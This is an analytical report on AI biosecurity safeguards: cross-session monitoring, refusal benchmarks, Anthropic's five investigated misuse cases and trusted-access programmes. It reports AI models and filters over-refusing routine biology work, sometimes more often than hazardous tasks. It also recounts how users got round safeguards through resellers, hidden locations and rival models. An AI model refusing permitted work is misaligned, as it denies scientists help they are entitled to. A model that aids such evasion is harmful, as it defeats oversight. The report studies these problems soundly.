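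The announcement also reflects a change in OpenAI's thinking. In July 2025, OpenAI concluded there was a low risk that someone could gather harmless pieces of information over several sessions and combine them into something dangerous. It based this on a test in which ChatGPT Agent gave novices no large advantage. A year later, it was building a system to look for patterns across sessions.

Anthropic soon offered something similar. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that business customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software will examine the data, and alerts will go to the customer's own staff. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready.

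Both designs greatly reduce the number of outsiders who can read confidential work. They also make it harder for the AI company to deal with false alarms. If only 0.2%, or even 15%, of alerts are real, a company that suspends accounts based only on an alert's category and severity will suspend mostly innocent customers. OpenAI's appeals process could correct some of these mistakes, but only if the customer gives up some of the privacy the system was meant to protect.

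Anthropic's version has a different weakness. It sends alerts to the customer, which is useful if a criminal has stolen an employee's password or the employee is the danger. The alerts are much less useful if the people running the business are the danger, because they would receive the warning about themselves. That situation is unlikely at the large banks that helped design the system, but it would matter more if small, little-known laboratories could use it too.

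Outsiders also have limited means of checking these promises. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details when it announced its system. Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and secure hardware can provide stronger guarantees than a written policy, because auditors can verify how a system handles data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. An update could change what the software looks for after a customer has agreed to it.

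Whether the loss of privacy is worthwhile depends partly on who reads the conversations. In the invented example, a person who reviewed every alarm would read about 5,000 harmless conversations to find nine or ten malicious ones. With a good automated second check, a person would read about 50 harmless ones. Better automated checks therefore protect privacy and save time, although software still has to scan all 10 million conversations.

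For the most capable models, the case for keeping records for a few weeks is fairly strong, because single alarms are hard to interpret. Thirty days may be too short. OpenAI thinks misuse could take months, and in that case the earliest conversations would be deleted before the later ones looked suspicious, unless the system had flagged them at the time. Keeping everything for a year would help, but it would also create a much larger store of private medical questions and unpublished research that someone could steal or misuse.

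## Tests of whether AI models can tell routine biology from dangerous requests

Anthropic and OpenAI each test their classifiers on their own examples, so their published figures are not fairly comparable. In 2026 three research teams published tests that put the same biology requests to models from several developers. Some models answered nearly every dangerous request, while others refused a lot of routine scientific work. The results differ on which error is more common, partly because the error counts depend on experts' judgments about what is dangerous.

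### How a refusal benchmark works

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests that researchers send to a model to see which ones it refuses. Experts write harmless and dangerous requests, label each one by risk and check one another's work. The researchers then count how many dangerous requests the model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses (over-refusal).

Neither count means much alone. A model that refused everything would never help an attacker, but it would be useless to everyone else. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, combine the two counts in a measure called Youden's J:

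J = d − h

Here *d* is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, and *h* is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, even if it refuses everything.

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested 19 models. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 95.3% of the requests in the riskiest group but also 91.5% of the harmless ones, so its J was only 0.04. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Its J of 0.79 was the highest in the test.

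J gives both errors equal weight, but a company may reasonably weight them differently. Harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones in actual use, so over-refusal affects far more people, but a single dangerous answer could do far more harm.

### BioTIER's 52 models

SecureBio published the largest of the three benchmarks, BioTIER, in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers had to reach a consensus before including it. The prompts fall into three tiers:

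- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 prompts about the very small part of biology that could most help someone cause a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for everyone except vetted safety testers.
- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts about research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified scientists.
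- **Related Biology** has 144 harmless prompts, which models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, with harmless questions about risky subjects.

The specialists varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three AI models then voted on whether each reply contained the requested content. A reply with a warning still counted as an answer.

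Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous prompts, counting the top two tiers together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and seven other versions of Claude refused more than 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Many of the models that refused least were older or smaller, so they may also have been less able to provide dangerous information. Anthropic reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models, and its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%.

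Over-refusal was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models, especially Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3% (refusing about 34 of 144), and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such refusals to errors of judgment about borderline prompts, because most of the refused prompts were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 would therefore probably refuse a school pupil less often than its rate suggests, and a virologist more often.

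Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July, within weeks of the original tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. A score can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps the same name.

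The change to Gemini barely affected its answers to harmless prompts, which SecureBio takes as evidence that a model can become safer without over-refusing. That is encouraging, but BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones. A filter that reacted to long, practical requests could block the dangerous prompts and allow most of the harmless ones, yet still hinder scientists, whose requests are often long and practical.

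The results also show that one company's caution achieves little while other companies' models are permissive. Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts drew reliable refusals from every model, and the least cautious model alone answered 95% of the 398. Most models answered every prompt on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that each of the four most cautious models answered. Using one model to check another's answers would help little if both had this gap.

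### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

Over-refusal looks much worse in the third benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on whole research tasks. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each based on published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. The text of a hazardous task looks like normal research, and the agent can find the danger only by analysing the attached data.

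Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work, which gives it a negative J. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports this tendency in the systems of all four companies tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

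Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked requests before the model could work on them. The filter for GPT-5.5, for example, stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

LatchBio, a San Francisco company where several of the researchers work, has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers AI developers benchmarks, audits, adversarial testing and identity checks for their users, according to its *Latch Biosecurity*. A developer that believes its safeguards are poor has more reason to buy these services. The researchers have publicly released only two of the 107 tasks, which is sensible for safety but makes their choice of tasks hard to check. BioTIER's prompts are also restricted. Several AI firms contributed to its development costs, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

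Commercial interest is not needed to explain why the results differ, because the benchmarks test different things.

| Benchmark | Harmless requests | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | General biology and harmless questions about risky subjects | Direct questions seeking risky knowledge | 0% to 24% | 6% to 96% |
| RefusalBench | Protein design involving human proteins | Similar tasks involving toxins or proteins from tightly regulated organisms | 0% to 92% | 0% to 100% |
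| BioSecBench-Refusal | Analyses adapted from published research | Realistic tasks with a hazard hidden in the data | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |

BioTIER tests whether a model will answer questions that an expert can recognise as dangerous by reading them. BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether an agent will discover a danger that the request does not mention, so it measures scientific skill as well as caution. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

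The benchmarks also differ in which refusals they count as mistakes. BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks are legitimate but potentially dual-use, and Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal agent might refuse some of them. Some would probably belong in BioTIER's middle tier, where refusing an unverified user is correct, so a refusal counted as an error in BioSecBench-Refusal could count as a success in BioTIER.

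The same model can get very different results on different benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of RefusalBench's harmless requests but under 30% of BioTIER's dangerous ones. Differences in tasks, settings or scoring could have contributed to this gap. A company that chose its own benchmark could probably find one that made its model look well balanced.

### Why wording is a weak guide

Legitimate experts and attackers use many of the same technical terms, and these terms also caused errors in the probes that He and colleagues studied. A request may not state its purpose, because an attacker can leave it out and a scientist developing an antidote may not think to explain it.

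Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to the surface of the text. They note that combinations with high refusal rates on routine tasks also had high rates on hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the correlation would also be high if some companies were more cautious than others about everything. It is more persuasive that the agents refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, because the routine tasks contain more of the words that people associate with danger.

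LatchBio's follow-up test supports this explanation. LatchBio gave six freely available safety classifiers 33 hazardous tasks and 40 routine ones, with the data included in the text. The classifier that caught the most hazardous tasks flagged 76% of them, but also flagged 55% of the routine ones. It labelled legitimate research as weapons-related 34 times and hazardous tasks only three times, so its correct flags were mostly for the wrong reason. Another classifier accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio acknowledges that some of these classifiers were not designed for biological data, and the test does not cover the more elaborate systems that large AI companies use.

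RefusalBench separates the subject of a request from its phrasing. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests, changing only the protein within each set. Across the models, refusals rose from 20.0% for harmless human proteins to 33.6% for proteins from more dangerous organisms and 41.8% for those in the riskiest group. The models were therefore responding to something more relevant than general scientific vocabulary. However, naming a dangerous organism doesn't make a request harmful, since studying the organism may be the best way to protect people from it.

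One remedy is to let the model examine the data before anyone decides whether to block the request. Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was told to do them. Asking the model to look for danger may have made it more likely to refuse any task. The researchers call the improvement preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few judgments were left to study.

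### When experts disagree

RefusalBench scores models against labels assigned by fixed rules, such as whether an organism is on an official list. The labels are consistent, but they are still judgments, and a rule based on the organism doesn't account for what the user is trying to do. Many requests in the riskiest group had a legitimate research context, so a model that refused all of them may have been wrong to refuse some.

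BioTIER relies on experts instead, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make subjective decisions about risk. Because the reviewers had to agree on every prompt, the final set does not show how often they disagreed at first. The prompts they disagreed on may also have been the most like the difficult requests that a company receives.

None of the three teams reports how often its human experts disagreed about a label. The BioTIER and RefusalBench teams did find high agreement among the AI models that scored replies, with BioTIER's three scorers unanimous about 96% of the time. But those models were judging whether a reply was a refusal, which is much easier than judging whether the request should have been refused.

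*CyberDualEval* (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in cybersecurity. Three annotators scored dual-use items in bands. Any two of them chose the same band only 52.5% of the time, though they were within one band of each other 86.8% of the time. Biologists might agree more or less often. If they agree about as often, a gap of a few percentage points between two cautious models could depend mainly on who wrote the labels.

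### What over-refusal costs researchers

Over-refusal is a problem in only a minority of models, as SecureBio says, but several of the most capable models, which scientists want to use, refuse the most. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of BioSecBench-Refusal, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when he uses leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration".

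Stricter safeguards do not always add protection. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of RefusalBench's harmless requests, and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every request in the riskiest group, so on this test the change blocked more legitimate requests without stopping any more of the riskiest ones. It might have stopped other kinds of dangerous requests that Weidener and colleagues did not include.

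A refusal rate that would be a minor annoyance in conversation could make an agent useless for long research tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If a project has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, its chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Unpredictable refusals are also hard to plan around. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports that Claude Opus refused elementary questions in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September the researcher sent one ordinary question about a laboratory method to two Claude models and four open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the others all answered. A colleague with expertise in the subject rated the answers from two of the open-weight models highest, above the one from Claude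 Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but it shows why a frustrated scientist might switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic could then no longer monitor their work.

### GovAI's proposed standard

AI companies have no agreed way to show that their safeguards are good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations for developers:

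1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless requests.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major version of a service separately, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.
4. Specify how the safeguards will become stronger as the model gives more uplift, even before it reaches the next official capability level.
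5. Explain how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access, meaning programmes that give vetted researchers capabilities withheld from the public, as models become more useful for science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers face fewer restrictions.

BioTIER's repeat tests are a good reason to adopt the fifth recommendation, since three of the four models changed substantially within weeks. The first recommendation will be harder to carry out because companies would have to agree on a benchmark, and the three published so far reward different behaviour. Reporting results from several benchmarks would be more informative, provided the companies do not train their models on the questions. Marshall and colleagues have withheld some prompts to detect such training.

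GovAI warns that current evaluations focus on the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a system of "safeguard levels" that would combine all three and show which kinds of attacker a service could withstand.

BioTIER's refusal score also does not measure whether an answer was correct or useful, so a model that confidently gives bad advice gets the same score as one that gives real help. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 most advanced models they tested often gave partial help with risky requests while adding caveats, which a count of refusals would miss. BioTIER also uses single questions in English and does not include attempts to get past the safeguards, whereas a determined attacker could rephrase a request or spread it over a long conversation.

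Benchmarks, like classifiers, also cover only dangers that experts already know about, so a model with a perfect score might still help with a new one. The scores don't measure whether a company would notice the person asking, because a model can refuse a dangerous request without anyone at the company looking at the account that sent it.

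## Five research projects that Anthropic investigated in 2026

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's staff investigated who had sent it and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described this case and four others in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

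Unlike benchmarks, these cases involve requests from people who were trying to get work done, and investigators could look at what else those people had asked. The classifier blocked the requests in the first case, limited the second project to weaker models, and let most of the work in the other three go ahead.

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the users could expose them to harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the purpose of the research as settled, although the article explains how hard it was to judge.

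### A blocked grant application

The application in the first case proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Such research could contribute to vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

The subject alone was enough to trigger the classifier, which blocked every exchange connected with the application, so Claude gave no help with it. Staff grew more suspicious because the application implied that civilians were doing the research, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They still investigated, and discovered the platform and its other customers, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

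Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and resumed developing the service within weeks. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers robustly guard the subjects they cover, and the classifier did stop the grant application. But after the operator returned, Claude helped edit other written work from the same chikungunya project, and Anthropic inferred from that work that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

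The scientists could also take requests that Claude refused to another company's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not name the rival model that received some of these requests or say whether it answered them. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can tell how long the refusals delayed the scientists.

### Bird flu research on the weakest models

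Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Health agencies could use such research to recognise a dangerous natural strain early. But the same knowledge could help someone deliberately create a dangerous strain, and the experiments carry a risk of accidents.

The researcher had a credible institutional background but had hidden their identity and location. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data and interpreting experiments. Investigators concluded from these messages that the project was at a very early stage and that the research group probably had physical access to the virus. Such access would make the project much more worrying than a plan alone.

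Anthropic's classifiers restrict its stronger models more tightly, so all of these conversations took place on two models from its weakest class, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired that model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the researcher limited help, which it calls primarily clerical. "Clerical" seems the wrong word for help with designing studies, but the help was plausibly limited, since neither model can do biology at an expert level.

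A safeguard succeeds when it pushes a user onto a weaker model, because the user gets less from each conversation, but that success is temporary. Companies retire old models, and the weakest model on sale in 2028 may be as capable as a strong one is now. Weaker models also tend to have weaker safeguards, as Haiku 4.5's low refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous prompts suggests. If Anthropic keeps giving its cheapest models the lightest protection, it will have to keep checking that they are still too weak to be of much help in misusing biology.

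### Three projects that the classifier allowed

The third case began with an account that turned out to belong to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to produce a complete draft of a grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, and described planned work with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities.

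The classifier did not intervene because the research was dual use and had a harmless stated aim. Anthropic says the knowledge would be equally useful for weakening a virus or keeping it dangerous. The account stood out for how people were using it. Investigators connected it to a group of accounts that the company had already banned.

This case also shows that monitoring accounts over time assumes each account is used by one person. If a dozen strangers share an account, a monitor may find a pattern in unrelated questions, or miss one customer's worrying questions among everyone else's ordinary ones.

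In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, and then software that could propose improved versions of them. The stated goal was an ordinary one, to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Gounder notes that the GLP-1 drugs, which many people take for diabetes and weight loss, came from research on the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster. But the software could also have produced harmful compounds, including some derived from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons.

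Investigators learned from the researcher's messages to Claude that the project was part of a state-supported programme. They also knew that international assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in the same place. Anthropic adds that the researchers cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design, which it takes as a sign that they knew about the risks. It probably is, but careful scientists cite such articles too.

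The fifth researcher was redesigning several toxins on a computer as part of a national research programme, mostly for what they described as therapeutic purposes. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of these proteins vague. This instruction is the oddest detail in the five cases. The researcher may have been hiding something from Anthropic or from readers of the reports, or may have wanted to protect unpublished work from competitors.

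The classifier let most of the work in both toxin cases proceed, as Anthropic had intended. The company built it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were trained scientists working on new molecules.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous. But a scientist who did identical work in a country where Claude is available would have broken no regional rule, and the classifier would have let most of that work through, as it did in these cases.

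### Biopreparat and the problem of intent

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". He was still concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Anthropic argues that people who openly state a wish to cause harm are often not very sophisticated. A capable group would present its work as vaccine or drug research, and its scientists might believe that description. The company's example is Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that secretly aimed to create, produce and weaponise biological agents. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and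 defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

The comparison raises a serious problem for any monitor that tries to judge a user's honesty. Even an AI that could always tell whether people were lying about why they wanted an answer would have cleared most of Biopreparat's staff. The evidence that something was wrong was in how the projects fitted together and who received the results, and an individual scientist's conversations might have revealed neither.

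But the argument can also justify too much suspicion. If sincere scientists may unknowingly be working on weapons, no amount of innocent behaviour can clear anyone at a distrusted institution. Biopreparat is a good reason not to treat a scientist's good intentions as proof that a programme is peaceful, but it is not evidence that any of Anthropic's five users belonged to a similar programme.

Even governments, which have intelligence services and can follow a country's research for decades, find it hard to detect attempts to misuse biology. In a collection of essays on biological weapons, the Nuclear Threat Initiative judged that 18 of the 44 countries it considered had probably never had a weapons programme, three had only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one at some point. Most of those 23 had abandoned their programmes by the time they joined the treaty banning such weapons,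 but some members still suspect one another. An AI company that sees a few weeks of one person's conversations is unlikely to do better.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that before linking a project to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the scientist's earlier publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the money, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme. Some of this is public, and an AI could collect it quickly once an investigator had a name. These checks would be much less useful for someone working at home with ordinary materials, who may have no publications, institution or grant. In the chikungunya case, one of the main reasons for suspicion was the involvement of a military institute, a clue that would be missing with a lone amateur.

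### Alarm and caution among outside experts

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence now at the Council on Strategic Risks, read the report before its release. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber says Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wants companies to restrict models with these abilities to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the CDC in 2025, also saw the report early. She thought it supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

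Both of them went further than Anthropic, which did not call anyone in the biology cases a weapons developer. The published cases do not contain the evidence needed to support Weber's claim about these scientists. He may still have good reasons for his view, since he used to be responsible for defence against such weapons.

Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as signs of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because all of them are current public health threats somewhere in the world. A military connection is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. He accepted that hiding from Anthropic could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it could equally be what ambitious scientists do when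 a company won't sell them the best tools. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, also thought the researchers could be legitimate scientists who wanted the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

The published evidence better supports Koblentz's reading. Someone in an unsupported country has to conceal their location to use Claude for anything, even to research a cure for malaria. Concealment is therefore much weaker evidence about the intentions of a scientist there than of one in Boston, who could open an account without it. The instruction to keep the progress reports vague is harder to explain this way, because it had nothing to do with getting access.

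The virus researcher Jason Kaelber is sceptical for a different reason. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he takes the danger from AI seriously but doubts that stronger safeguards on general-purpose models would do much to prevent biological threats, because he thinks other kinds of AI matter more in designing biological products. The venom project partly supports his view. Claude helped build the design software, but the researcher could then have run it without Claude, and Anthropic might not have seen any of its output.

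### Thirty days of state-linked research

Anthropic staff also worked in the other direction, starting with institutions and reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions". They found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which makes the result sound considerably worse than it was.

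Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say how many of the projects had this potential. "Most" of 35 means at least 18, so the number could be anywhere from two or three to 17. Either way, most of the users were doing ordinary science, even though staff had selected them for their links to states that the company distrusts, so an institution's name establishes little about a user's work.

The review is more manageable than reading classifier alerts because a small team can examine 35 projects properly in a month, but not thousands of flagged conversations. A project also contains far more information than a single question, including its funding, its collaborators and the order in which its questions arose. However, staff can review only activity they have already linked to an institution. The review would therefore have missed the users who hid their affiliations most successfully, and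 they may be the ones the company most wants to find.

### Can a classifier permit the benefits and prevent the harm?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas. It therefore wants to combine classifiers with information about accounts and institutions, some retention of conversations, and trusted access for scientists it has vetted.

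Part of this is true as a matter of logic. If a drug developer and a weapons scientist send exactly the same text, a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike. Youden's J, which RefusalBench uses to measure how well a model separates the two groups, is therefore zero on such requests, and better training cannot raise it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) made essentially the same argument more than a year before Anthropic's report, so the point does not depend on the company's evidence.

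How much the overlap between dangerous and harmless requests matters depends on its size. Suppose a classifier can recognise 60% of dangerous requests from the text, and the other 40% look exactly like 5% of the harmless ones. If it blocks only the requests it recognises, J (the share of dangerous requests blocked minus the share of harmless ones blocked) is 0.60. If it also blocks the ambiguous requests, it stops every dangerous request but refuses 5% of the harmless ones, so J rises to 0.95. Many companies would accept that. But if the ambiguous requests looked like half of the harmless ones, blocking them would lower J to 0.50, which is worse than the 0.60 from letting them through.

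These numbers are invented, and the five cases cannot provide real ones because they do not show how many harmless users ask Claude similar things. The overlap is probably small among the general public and large among professional biologists. If so, Anthropic's conclusion is close to right for a model sold to laboratories but too pessimistic for one used mostly for homework.

The toxin cases are odd evidence for what classifiers cannot do. The classifier allowed that work because Anthropic had decided it should, so the cases show what the company chose to permit, not how well a classifier could have enforced a different policy. Claude Fable 5, which nobody in the five biology cases used, supports the company's conclusion better. Its broader restrictions, even after Anthropic narrowed them in August, would probably have interrupted much of the toxin research, but they also made the model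 unsuitable for professional biologists.

Some of the context that investigators relied on was also in the conversations. The venom researcher had told Claude about the state programme, and the person who wrote the progress reports had explicitly asked for vagueness. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time may miss the significance of such remarks, but an automated monitor with access to the whole history could pass them to a human reviewer. Anthropic therefore has a good case against relying on a classifier that reads single exchanges, but it has shown much less about what a monitor could do with weeks of stored text.

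It is also unclear how far to trust Anthropic's account of its own system, because the company chose the cases, estimated how much help Claude had given and judged how well the classifiers had performed. It says that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. These cases can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because they include no attempts that the company missed. We also can't tell from them how often investigations end with an innocent explanation, since the company had little reason to publish such investigations.

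In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) reports accusations that AI companies are spreading panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint about verification is fair. Weber and Monarez read the report early, but that is not the same as checking the conversations behind it. The cases also support policies that Anthropic already favoured, including storing business customers' conversations, which many of those customers disliked.

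The suggestion that the report is merely advertising is less convincing, because a company that wanted only to impress people would probably have left out the operator who came back within days and the reseller's customer who got a full grant application from Opus 5 in an hour. These admissions make the report's basic facts more believable. They give less support to its judgments, such as how much Claude helped the bird flu researcher, because the company could be honest and still get these wrong.

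An independent reviewer could check those judgments by reading the conversations in confidence, without publishing anyone's name. No US law requires such a review. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts, but stressed in a LinkedIn post quoted by Gounder that these efforts were voluntary. He wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, similarly complained that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", Common Dreams reported.

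More information about users would have helped Anthropic in all five cases, but perhaps not in the way its conclusion implies. An identity check would have shown that the users were real scientists, at least some of them at credible institutions. Anthropic could then have refused them because of their country or employer, as it already does under its regional policy, but it still would not have known what the research was for.

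## Vetted access for biologists and what companies do after an alert

A classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish a virologist at a vaccine institute from an anonymous account that sends the same question. Knowing who the user is makes it possible to tell them apart, though it does not show what their research is for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore set up trusted access programmes, which relax some restrictions for users the companies have checked.

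These checks are good at keeping out lone amateurs but much worse at spotting a dishonest scientist with a real job. They also give a company more to act on after an alert, though it still has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision months before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and did not tell the police.

### What biologists have to show

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Applicants need a verifiable identity, a confirmed link to the organisation and a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and supervised teaching.

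The organisation also confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who oversees the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Much of this depends on promises the applicant makes by ticking boxes. OpenAI can ask for documents and suspend access whenever it considers this necessary, but the terms do not mention inspections.

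Some institutions that already have contracts with OpenAI can use its models with fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the models give these institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block help with weaponisation, and the company keeps monitoring for abuse. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. The model's preview was open only to US customers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research*.

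At Anthropic, vetting mostly changes which safeguards apply. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2 and only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, but both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and the vetted version scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely reduce performance in general science. The gap is presumably much wider in virology or toxin research, where the safeguards are meant to intervene. Life scientists apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic's 30-day storage rule still covers them by default.

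According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company still limited most biologists to its weaker Opus models in August 2026. It had just enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government for access to Mythos-class models.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), it promises "trusted researchers" its latest AI systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures, but does not say who counts as trusted. It has also promised accelerated access to its science tools for researchers at all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories. Those researchers have already been through their employer's checks, which probably makes them easy for an AI company to accept.

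### What vetting can catch

Vetting works best against someone working alone at home, who is the greatest concern if ordinary materials are enough to cause harm. They have no organisation to name on the application form, so they have to use the public model. Vetting also lets a company keep the public classifier strict without blocking professional biologists, who can apply for separate access.

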